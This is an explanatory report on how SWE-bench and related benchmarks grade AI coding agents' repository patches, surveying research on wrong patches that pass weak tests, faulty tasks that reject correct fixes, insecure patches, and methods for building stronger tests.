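# Security and reliability failures of AI coding agents on real repository issues

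## How issue-resolution benchmarks grade a coding agent

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. Software companies and open-source projects use these agents to fix reported problems in their code, a job that programmers used to do. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well agents do this mainly with SWE-bench and its successors, benchmarks that give an agent old problem reports from real projects and run tests on its fixes. The best score in 2023 was about 2%. The best scores on the version called Verified now exceed 95%, and researchers disagree about how far such a score rules out wrong fixes, broken features and insecure code.

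Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. A project's code and its history make up its repository, and each saved state in that history is a commit. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an issue, a short written report. To resolve the issue, someone writes a patch, a set of code changes, and submits it to the project as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, reviews the pull request and merges it, asks for changes or rejects it.

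An agent starts from the same issue text but works inside a scaffold, or harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and runs the loop. The research group Epoch AI describes its simple scaffold on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the output, and takes the next, without network access, until it submits its work. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score considerably. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the same OpenAI models in two scaffolds on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 resolved 50.5% of the issues with a bare command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano resolved 37.4% and 52.1%, respectively.

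### One task, from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, works through a failed attempt that shows the whole procedure. The attempt was to fix an issue in Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. The person who filed the issue reported that one of Sphinx's extensions misformatted the heading "Other Parameters" whenever a certain setting was on. They also pointed to the suspect code and included an example that reproduced the error.

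The model in this case was SWE-Llama, which the researchers had trained for the purpose. It received the issue text and the files changed by the reference patch, which is the human-written fix that the project had merged. This input came to about 21,000 tokens. The model had no tools, so it wrote its patch without running anything. Its patch edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the reference patch checks the setting first.

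SWE-Llama did not have access to the tests used to grade its patch. One of these hidden tests generates documentation with a Sphinx setting switched off and compares the result with the expected text. The patch failed this test, so the benchmark recorded the task as unresolved. Someone who used Sphinx with the setting on might have been happy with the patch, but every project that kept it off would have started to get the wrong output.

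Current agents can do much more before they submit. They can search the repository, reproduce the bug, and run the project's existing tests on their own fix, but the grading has stayed the same.

### How SWE-bench turns pull requests into tasks

To build the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django and scikit-learn. They kept those that had been merged, that referred to an issue they resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that changed the project's test files, which suggests the contributor had also written a test for the problem. That left 11,407. A script then split each pull request by file path, using the changes to test files as the task's tests and all other changes as the reference patch. The task description is the issue text plus any comments made before the first commit of the fix, which keeps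 out later discussion of the solution.

Next, for each candidate, the researchers reset the repository to the commit before the fix, installed the software, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which represents the problem in the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that existing behaviour still works. The researchers dropped candidates with no fail-to-pass tests. They also dropped those where the first run stopped on an unknown name, because a test that calls a function first created in the human fix would require the agent to guess the function's name.

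At the end, 2,294 tasks remained. The median task comes from a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines, and its reference patch changes about 15 lines, usually within a single function. The task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

All of these tests are in the test files that the original pull request edited. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the rest of the project's test suite does not run. A patch can therefore break a distant part of the project without affecting the verdict.

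### The rule for "resolved"

Grading repeats the steps above with the agent's patch in place of the human one. The grading program resets the repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not fit the code, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, it scores zero. Otherwise the issue counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that produces no result counts as a failure. The benchmark's headline figure follows directly:

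Resolve rate = (issues whose patch passes all grading tests ÷ all issues in the benchmark) × 100%

Take a toy benchmark of five issues, each with two fail-to-pass and fifty pass-to-pass tests:

| Issue | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 50 of 50 | Yes |
| B | 2 of 2 | 50 of 50 | Yes |
| C | 2 of 2 | 49 of 50 | No |
| D | 1 of 2 | 50 of 50 | No |
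| E | 0 of 2 | 50 of 50 | No |

The resolve rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, even though the five patches together pass 256 of 260 tests. Patches C and E both score zero, although C may have fixed the reported bug completely and broken one other thing, while E may have changed nothing important.

In their first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues examined the patches that applied to the code but did not resolve the issue. Most passed no fail-to-pass tests. About 60% to 70% of those left all test results unchanged, and the rest broke behaviour that had worked before. Leaderboards usually report only the resolve rate, which does not show this difference.

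### Verified and Pro

Some of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks were nearly impossible because the issue text was vague or the tests required details it never mentioned. OpenAI therefore worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner subset, released in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale, or if it had another major fault, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, it kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and chose others at random to reach a total of 500.

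In one task that passed the screening, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue includes the crash, and the test checks that the same input now gives the right expression. Many tasks in Verified are this small. Brand and Denain break down the screeners' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need: less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django.

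*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is intended to be a harder benchmark. It leaves out any task whose reference patch changes only a few lines. The human fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three parts. Most published scores refer to the public part, which has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI withholds another 858 tasks to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

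Larger changes make it more likely that an agent will build something reasonable that fails the tests. To reduce that risk, people rewrote the issue texts for SWE-bench Pro and added requirements, such as the URLs a new feature must handle. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. Agents therefore get more detail than most real issues provide, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures how well agents carry out a detailed specification rather than how well they cope with a vague one. An issue counts as resolved under the same rule as in SWE-bench.

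### Scores since 2023

The best model in the first SWE-bench experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. By August 2024 the leading agents had reached 20% on the full set, and OpenAI measured 33.2% for GPT-4o on the new Verified subset. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified in November 2025, VentureBeat reported, and Claude Opus 5 reached 96.0% in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure matches the score R&D World (2026) lists for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

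That last climb probably overstates the models' progress. Deng and colleagues report that the best model of autumn 2025 scored 43.6% when given the full requirements, so the starting point depends heavily on the set-up. Scores from late 2026 have the same problem. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, cites 89.9% on Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, from a website that collects developers' self-reported scores. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standardized set-up and covers a different selection of models, the best public result in September 2026 was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The same model scored 51.5% on the start-ups' private code.

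Developers have begun to list other benchmarks first. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement begins with FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, on which the model scores 49.1% and 69.9%.

### What the verdict can hide

An issue counts as "resolved" when a particular set of tests passes. A maintainer would want to know several other things about the code, and the result can be uninformative or misleading about each of them.

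The tests may accept a wrong patch (a false pass). If the Sphinx contributors had tested only with the setting switched on, SWE-Llama's patch could have counted as a success. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code.

The opposite error is a false fail, in which a correct patch fails the tests. Epoch AI gives the example of an agent that renames a method while tidying up the code. The software works, but the hidden tests still call the old name. Screening has not eliminated such errors, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in Pro are faulty in some way.

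A regression is a patch that breaks something that worked before, whether or not it also fixes the issue. (Jimenez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for patches that break something and pass no fail-to-pass test.) The score can fail to show a regression in two ways. If no grading test covers the broken feature, the patch can still count as resolved. If a test does catch the damage, the patch scores zero, the same as a harmless patch that fixes nothing, even though merging it would leave the project worse off.

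Finally, a patch can fully resolve the issue and still open a new vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, an issue might report that a search box rejects names with a hyphen. An agent could fix this by inserting whatever the user types directly into the database query. A search for Smith-Jones would then work and the tests would pass, but a visitor could read or delete other people's records by typing database commands into the box. Ordinary tests check that the software does what its users want, and they seldom include the inputs an attacker would try.

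Work on this last problem relies on two public catalogues and one technique. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of security weakness, and lists the flaw in the search box as CWE-89, SQL injection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own number. Static analysis searches code, without running it, for suspect patterns such as a user's input flowing unchecked into a database query. It produces false alarms as well as real finds.

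## Four readings of a high benchmark score

Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but researchers who have examined the benchmarks closely are cautious about concluding from high scores that agents now fix nearly every bug they are given. Some think the tests accept too many wrong patches. Others think that faulty tasks distort the scores, that ordinary tests cannot detect insecure code, or that agents do badly partly because of the conditions in which researchers run them. Several researchers accept more than one of these arguments.

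### Weak tests accept wrong patches

The tests in SWE-bench come from pull requests. Contributors wrote them to show that their own fix worked, and a maintainer could also read the code. Using the same tests in a benchmark is more demanding, because they have to separate every right fix from every wrong one, including mistakes the contributor never thought of.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, argue that SWE-bench scores are too high because testing is rarely exhaustive. They call a patch that passes the tests "plausible", a term from earlier research on automatic program repair, and call it "correct" only if it also does what the developers expect. A resolve rate counts plausible patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, estimate that about one in five passing patches from leading agents on SWE-bench Verified is wrong.

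Tests can miss a mistake because they never run the code that the patch affects or don't check its result closely enough. One task in SWE-bench Pro asks the agent to add a cache, which stores data so that the program doesn't have to fetch it again. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

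A harder benchmark does not solve this, because hard tasks can also have tests that accept bad solutions. Yu and colleagues found that the tests could be strengthened about as often on SWE-bench Pro as on Verified, although agents scored far lower on Pro.

The human fix is not always a safe standard either, because an agent that repeats the original contributor's mistake can pass that contributor's tests. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of pull requests in which the second repairs a defect that the first introduced. When they gave agents the task from the first pull request, the agents seldom avoided the defect.

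### Faulty tasks reject good patches

Tests written around one fix also reject correct solutions that differ from it. The issue text may not help an agent avoid this, because it was written in a conversation between people who could ask each other what they meant. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions gets no credit.

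OpenAI is the most prominent proponent of this view. When progress on Verified slowed, it examined in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. It concluded that at least 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject working solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

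On this view, faulty tasks matter more as agents improve, because a growing share of the agents' failures don't reflect their ability. Even an agent that can solve every fair task will fail some unfair ones. OpenAI sells coding agents and has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, has come to a similar conclusion. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired or removed the faulty tasks they found in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The best agent then resolved nearly all the remaining tasks. Many of the repairs spelled out requirements that the tests already enforced, so the agents also had better instructions.

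### Functional tests overlook attackers

Haynes (2026) argues in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that tests describe what code should do, whereas security depends on what an attacker must not be able to do. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which sells security tools.

One of Haynes's examples comes from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. When a program assigned an array to itself in a certain way, the compiled code recorded the array's length before copying its contents. Later bounds checks could pass when they should have failed. The fix was to copy the contents before recording the length. Every functional test in the project still passes with those two lines swapped back.

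Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks measure whether a feature works and ignore its security requirements. They study "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and barely review the code. These users' requests may also leave out the security requirements, because they may know nothing about the feature's risks. The agent then has to work out the requirements for itself.

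Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks involving code that had once needed a security fix. Of the patches that passed the functional tests, 57% left the flaw exploitable. This is strong evidence that passing functional tests does not make code safe, but it does not show how often an ordinary bug fix is dangerous, because Endor Labs chose tasks where a human had already made a security mistake.

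### The set-up explains much of the gap

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests in Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR warns against treating this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a review and try again. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. It also notes that newer models might do better than the ones it studied, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

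In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents worked with a simulated user who answered questions and pointed out remaining problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved 12.5% of the tasks in one turn and 81.9% within eight. Part of that rise comes from the design, because the user's first message was often vague and nearly a third of the tasks included a second issue that came up only later. But the ranking also changed, with Claude Fable 5.1 leading after one turn and GPT-6 Astra after eight. Someone who plans to work alongside an agent may therefore choose the wrong one if they rely on a single-attempt test.

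The scaffold also affects security. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, also from Endor Labs, compared the same model in two scaffolds, Cursor and Claude Code, and found that it produced noticeably more secure patches in Cursor. In some cases the model wrote working code in both, but only the Cursor version applied the security check everywhere it was needed. Haynes also reports that working patches from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were secure more often than those from the earlier Fable 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

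### Which of these can be true together

Yu and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. OpenAI's audits found correct patches that fail, which contradicts the claim that passing is necessary. A benchmark can have both problems, because its tests can be too lax about one behaviour and too strict about another. OpenAI's list of faults in SWE-bench Pro includes both. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) study overly strict tests and call their work the "mirror image" of the research on weak ones.

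The two errors push the score in opposite directions. If c is the share of issues an agent fixes correctly, a the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, and b the share of correct patches that they reject, then:

Resolve rate = c × (1 − b) + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones. Here is what would happen to a weak and a strong agent on 100 issues:

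| Issues fixed correctly | Resolve rate | Wrong patches among those that pass | Correct patches among those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38% | 14 of 38 | 6 of 62 |
| 90 | 74% | 2 of 74 | 18 of 26 |

The same tests overstate the weak agent's success rate and understate the strong agent's. Most of the weak agent's failures are real, while most of the strong agent's are correct patches that the tests wrongly reject. The numbers are only an illustration, since real tests do not err at a fixed rate, but they show why researchers studying different generations of agents can reach different conclusions about the same benchmark. Even a roughly accurate score would not be enough to decide whether to merge a particular patch, because some passing patches would still be wrong if the two kinds of error cancelled out.

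At 96.0%, Claude Opus 5 fails only about 20 of Verified's 500 tasks. OpenAI counts at least 82 tasks whose tests reject working solutions, so the model must pass most of the tests that OpenAI considers unfair. It may infer the unstated details from the surrounding code. It may also have seen the original fixes in training, and OpenAI found signs of such exposure in every leading model it tested. Faulty tasks can lower the model's score by at most four percentage points, but they make some of its successes harder to trust.

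Weak and strict tests can coexist, but people who worry about one or the other may still disagree about a particular patch. In one Django task, the agent has to change how the software passes a database password to another program. Yu and colleagues count a patch as wrong if, unlike the reference patch, it cannot handle a password that is not stored as text. Someone worried about strict tests could reply that the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, never mentions such passwords. The two sides disagree about whether "correct" means matching the reference patch or doing what the issue asked.

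Adding tests to catch more wrong patches may also reject more correct ones, and Aggarwal and Hu caution that loosening a strict test may let wrong patches through. They also point out that it is easier to prove a test is too weak than too strict. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak, but showing that a test is too strict requires someone to judge that a rejected patch was correct, often against a vaguely worded issue.

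The argument about security would hold even if every functional test were sound, because functional tests don't check for security. But the evidence for it also comes from tests, and security tests can have the same faults. Compagna found some that expect details almost no one could guess, such as a complicated error message copied from the reference patch, and excluded those tasks from the scores. A patch can also pass a test for one known vulnerability and still be insecure, because the test is unlikely to detect other flaws that the agent may have introduced.

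METR's caveats are compatible with most of these findings. Agents could be producing many wrong or insecure patches because nobody reviews their first attempt. However, METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests, which conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's finding that unfair tests are common. A small check supported METR's assumption, with an exception in only one of 27 issues. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find unfair tests, so both results could be right about the failures they examined.

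The disagreement is clearer over how far better models and scaffolds will make the code secure. Haynes notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies and ran in different scaffolds, produced almost the same share of secure patches. Haynes says this looks "more like a property of the problem" than a weakness of one model. Two models are thin evidence for that, and their improvement over their predecessors suggests that the current level isn't fixed. Still, neither the new models nor the better scaffold closed the gap between working and secure patches, and more than half of the working patches remained vulnerable in each case.

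These disagreements come down to questions that evidence can help answer:

- Does a patch that passes the tests actually fix the issue?
- When a patch fails, is the agent or the test at fault?
- Did the agent work out the fix, or had it already seen the answer?
- How often does a fix for an ordinary issue create a vulnerability?
- How often is an agent's code insecure when the task involves security?
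- Can an agent repair a vulnerability once someone has told it about the problem?
- Would the project's maintainers merge the patch?
- How often do agents' changes cause trouble in real projects, where people can review them and ask for corrections?

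## Does a patch that passes the tests fix the issue?

A patch that passes the tests usually fixes the issue, but not reliably enough to merge it based on the tests alone. Several research groups have applied stricter checks to passing patches from SWE-bench Verified and rejected between about 8% and 32% of them, depending on the method. These checks cover only what the code does, so the figures leave out patches that work but that maintainers would reject for other reasons.

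### How a wrong patch gets through

Grading skips the test files that the original pull request left unchanged, so a patch can pass despite failing tests in those files. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each project on 877 passing patches by three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands). They excluded unstable tests and failures that concerned only formatting. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. Counting those as failures lowers the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

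One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for a Django issue about session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. Django was supposed to write this data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the grading tests but failed a test of the function that reads the older format, apparently because the writing and reading functions were incompatible. Django's developers had already written that test, but it was in a file that the grading program never ran.

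Running every test file would fix that problem with little extra effort, but it would not help where the developers never wrote a suitable test.

Some tests never run the code that contains the mistake. Django's "escape" function replaces certain characters with codes so that web pages display them safely, and its "urlize" function reverses those codes before it turns web addresses into links. One issue called for a change to the format of the codes, so the reference patch updates both functions. The agent TRAE changed only "escape", and its patch passed because the tests never ran the affected part of "urlize". Li, Xu and colleagues use this case in *Probe to Generate* (2026) to introduce a method for finding weak tests. In 211 tasks where they improved the tests, the original tests ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines in and around the fix.

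Other tests run the right code without checking the result closely. Another Django fix concerned a class that splits a long list into pages. Looping over it was supposed to produce page objects rather than plain lists, because other code relies on those objects. The test converted the output into a plain list before comparing the contents, so it could not detect the difference. Li and colleagues generated three wrong versions of the fix that returned plain data, and all three passed.

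The researchers could produce at least one wrong version of the fix that passed the tests for 385 of the 500 tasks in Verified, so weak tests are common, although agents may not make those mistakes. They examined 77 of the tasks by hand and most often blamed too few test inputs (43 tasks). In 15 tasks the tests covered only some of the code paths that the fix had changed, in 13 they checked the result too loosely, and in six they ran in an unrealistically clean environment.

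### Comparing a patch with the reference

If a patch is wrong and the reference patch is right, the two must behave differently on some input. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to look for such inputs. For each passing patch that is not identical to the reference patch, it works as follows:

1. It runs the project's tests with each patch in place and records which functions call which. From these records it selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
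2. It gives both patches and the surrounding code to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch and keeps those that always pass with one and fail at least once with the other.

In one issue, a user of the algebra library SymPy reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". SymPy's class for points in a plane, Point2D, rejects imaginary coordinates. The error came from a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, the function always returned a value that Python treats as true, so every point appeared to have an imaginary coordinate.

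The reference patch repairs the check by testing whether the imaginary part is known to be different from zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Here is how each version handles two points with evaluation off, where *i* is the imaginary unit:

| Point | Before the fix | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Accepts the point | Accepts the point |
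| (*i*, 1) | Error | Error | Accepts the point |

The user's complaint is about the first row, and both patches resolve it. CodeStory's patch fails the test that PatchDiff generated for the second row, because it removes the false alarm by disabling the check that raises it.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests would have missed about four-fifths of those 260.

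A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be right, so this figure is not the share of wrong patches, though Li and colleagues cite it that way. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that the reference patch is evidence of what the software should do, but that some of its details may be unrelated to the issue. A person still has to decide whether a given difference matters.

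Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They first classified how each patch departed from the reference:

| Difference from the reference patch | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same change in a different way | 36 | Adds a comma to a printed tuple (a Python list type) only when it isn't empty, whereas the reference always adds one |
| Makes an extra change | 21 | Adds special handling for an input of zero |
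| Has no change in common with the reference | 16 | Alters the definition of a class, whereas the reference alters the condition for reporting an error |
| Leaves out a change | 4 | Prevents an unwanted warning in one function but not in a second one |

The agents were much more likely to do too much than too little. Extra changes can make software more robust, and 13 of the 21 patches in that row handled additional situations explicitly. But extra changes also caused the errors in 8 of the 22 patches that the researchers judged definitely wrong.

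Half of those 22 were regressions like the SymPy patch, which fixed the issue but broke something else. Another six fixed the issue only for some inputs. In one of these, a scikit-learn function was supposed to accept any fraction between 0 and 1 for a setting, but still crashed on some. Three patches included an unnecessary change that did harm, such as a duplicated line that added every item to a list twice. The last two contained plain programming errors. One tried to catch an error type it had never defined, which went unnoticed because the tests never ran that line.

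Only four of the 77 patches were definitely correct. For 51 others, the researchers could not decide whether the patch was correct because the issue did not specify the expected behavior. In one issue, a user reported that Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when saving a figure in a certain format, and asked only for the crash to stop. The agent's patch prevents the crash, but a reloaded figure is no longer connected to its drawing area. With the reference patch, the drawing area remains accessible.

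Wang and colleagues estimated the overall share of wrong patches by assuming that the patches they inspected were typical of all 260, which gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 had failed the developers' full tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference, for a total of about 97 out of 877, or about 11%. The paper's margin of error for a sample of 77 gives a range of roughly 8% to 14%.

The 11% estimate is conservative because it counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, and because PatchDiff used a small, inexpensive model that probably missed some differences. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty comes from issues that are too vague to determine whether a patch is correct.

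### Writing stronger tests

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time, whereas a benchmark's tests have to work for any patch. SWE-bench+, a study that classified one agent's passing patches by hand, provided early evidence that the existing tests were inadequate. Yu and colleagues later reported that UTBoost, a tool that has a language model write additional tests, exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed the existing ones. On SWE-bench Verified, however, it improved the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks.

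Yu and colleagues developed SWE-ABS to find more of the weak spots. It uses GPT-5 and works in two stages. In the first, the model writes new tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, then revises any that seem tied to details of the reference patch. The tool uses program slicing to find code that these tests still miss. Starting from the lines that the reference patch changes, it traces the lines in the same function or class that affect them or depend on them. The model then writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

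The second stage looks for code that the tests run but do not check properly. The model rewrites the reference patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. In one task, a program that reads data files has to recognize the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The model wrote a version that recognizes "NO" and "no" but not "No", and this version passed the original tests.

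A majority vote of three language-model judgments determines whether each rewritten patch is relevant to the issue and behaves differently. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If a version is equivalent to the reference patch but fails a test, the model loosens that test.

The second stage made more difference than the search for missed lines. The first round of new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on wrong versions in the second stage raised it to 251. Getting tests to check the right thing was apparently a bigger problem than getting them to run the relevant code.

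In the Django task about the database password, the original test lacks one small check. The password goes into an environment variable, a named value that Python requires to be text. The reference patch converts the password with "str(passwd)", while many agents pass "passwd" unchanged. Both versions pass the original test because its password, "secret", is already text. SWE-ABS adds a test with the number 123456, and the version without the conversion fails.

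Twenty-five passing patches had this same omission, so agreement between agents is weak evidence that a fix is right. Li and colleagues noticed another weakness in the original test, which replaces the PostgreSQL program that receives the password with a stand-in that always succeeds. A patch that ignores errors from the real program would therefore pass too.

Yu and colleagues applied their tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. That drop of 16.6 points is a share of all 500 tasks. The share of its passing patches that were false passes is larger:

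False-pass share = (old resolve rate − new resolve rate) ÷ old resolve rate

TRAE originally passed 394 tasks and kept 311 of those passes, so it lost 83, or 21.1%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, originally in second place, lost 60 of its 387 passes, or 15.5%, and moved up to first. All 30 agents changed places, so weak tests can affect agents' rankings as well as their scores.

### Did the stronger tests reject good patches?

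The objection about differences from the reference patch applies here too, because SWE-ABS uses that patch to decide what its tests should expect. Yu and colleagues reviewed all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with tests that required incidental details, despite efforts to keep such details out.

In one of the 53, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The reference patch fixes the crash and also happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, although the issue set no limit. A patch that fixed the crash but displayed the full text would have failed that test.

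The researchers corrected the tests in all 53 tasks before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Without those tasks, the total is 1,683, or 15.2% of passing patches, so flawed tests of this kind cannot account for most of the rejections. But nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks where the tool had already confused the reference patch with the requirement, and the result depends on how well the corrections worked.

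Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they attribute 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, with the rest split among type errors, mishandled edge cases and other mistakes. One logic error involved a Django button that saves a copy of a record as a new one. The button should appear for anyone with permission to add records, but the agent's patch showed it only to people who also had permission to change existing records.

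Yu and colleagues give an updated breakdown in slides for the ICML machine-learning conference, with 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors. They report an agreement score of 0.67 between the people who classified the patches, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither version of the breakdown has a category for correct patches that the tests rejected by mistake. The categories help explain what agents get wrong, but they don't show how many of the 2,184 rejections were justified.

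Li and colleagues guarded against this problem more strictly. They also generated tests from wrong versions of the reference patch, but then rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. They discarded any test that failed on a rewrite. A language model then screened the remaining tests for requirements that merely reflected how the reference patch works. Together these steps removed 23% of the candidate tests.

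Far fewer patches failed the remaining tests. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code lost 32 of its 394 passes, compared with 83 under SWE-ABS. Across the ten leading agents, 329 of about 3,850 passing patches failed, or 8.5%. Two of the researchers reviewed 66 of these and concluded that they were invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case. This makes 8.5% one of the better-supported figures, but it probably leaves out many invalid patches because Li and colleagues ended up with new tests for only 211 of the 500 tasks.

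### What formal specifications add

Even a benchmark with many tests checks only some of the possible inputs. A formal specification is a precise logical statement of what the code must do for every input it is supposed to handle. If a program can prove that the code satisfies the specification, the code will behave as specified even on inputs that no test tried.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in Verified. One task concerns histograms in Matplotlib, where the visible area sometimes cut off part of the plot. The specification requires every point to lie inside a rectangle and each of the rectangle's four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous rectangle with a tiny plot in the middle would count as correct. A proof of both conditions covers every histogram, whereas a test could check only a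 few.

Verifying everything that the new code calls would be impractical, so the specification includes axioms, which are statements about unchanged functions that the proof takes for granted. Ma and colleagues check these by running the real functions on many inputs. The proof applies to a version of the fix written in a form that the verification software can handle, not to the Python patch itself. When an agent submits both, language models judge whether they do the same thing.

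The paper's best-known result comes from counterexamples rather than proofs. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 tasks in the ordinary way, and it resolved 425, or 85.0%. For each passing patch, a language model then used the formal specification to search for a counterexample, meaning a test that fails with the agent's patch and passes with the reference patch. It found counterexamples for 134 patches and none for the other 291, which cover 58.2% of the tasks.

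Of the 425 patches that passed the tests, 134 were false passes, or 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between two resolve rates, both of which are shares of all 500 tasks. One passage in the appendix still describes this audit as not yet run and reports a rate of 29% for a similar audit.

The search is strict in some respects. The researchers rerun each proposed counterexample, let a patch keep its pass if the search is inconclusive, and exclude tests of behaviour that the task does not require. Deciding what a task requires takes judgment, and Wang and colleagues could not decide this for 51 of their 77 patches. The specifications don't fully settle the question, because Ma and colleagues generated them with access to the reference patch and the hidden tests.

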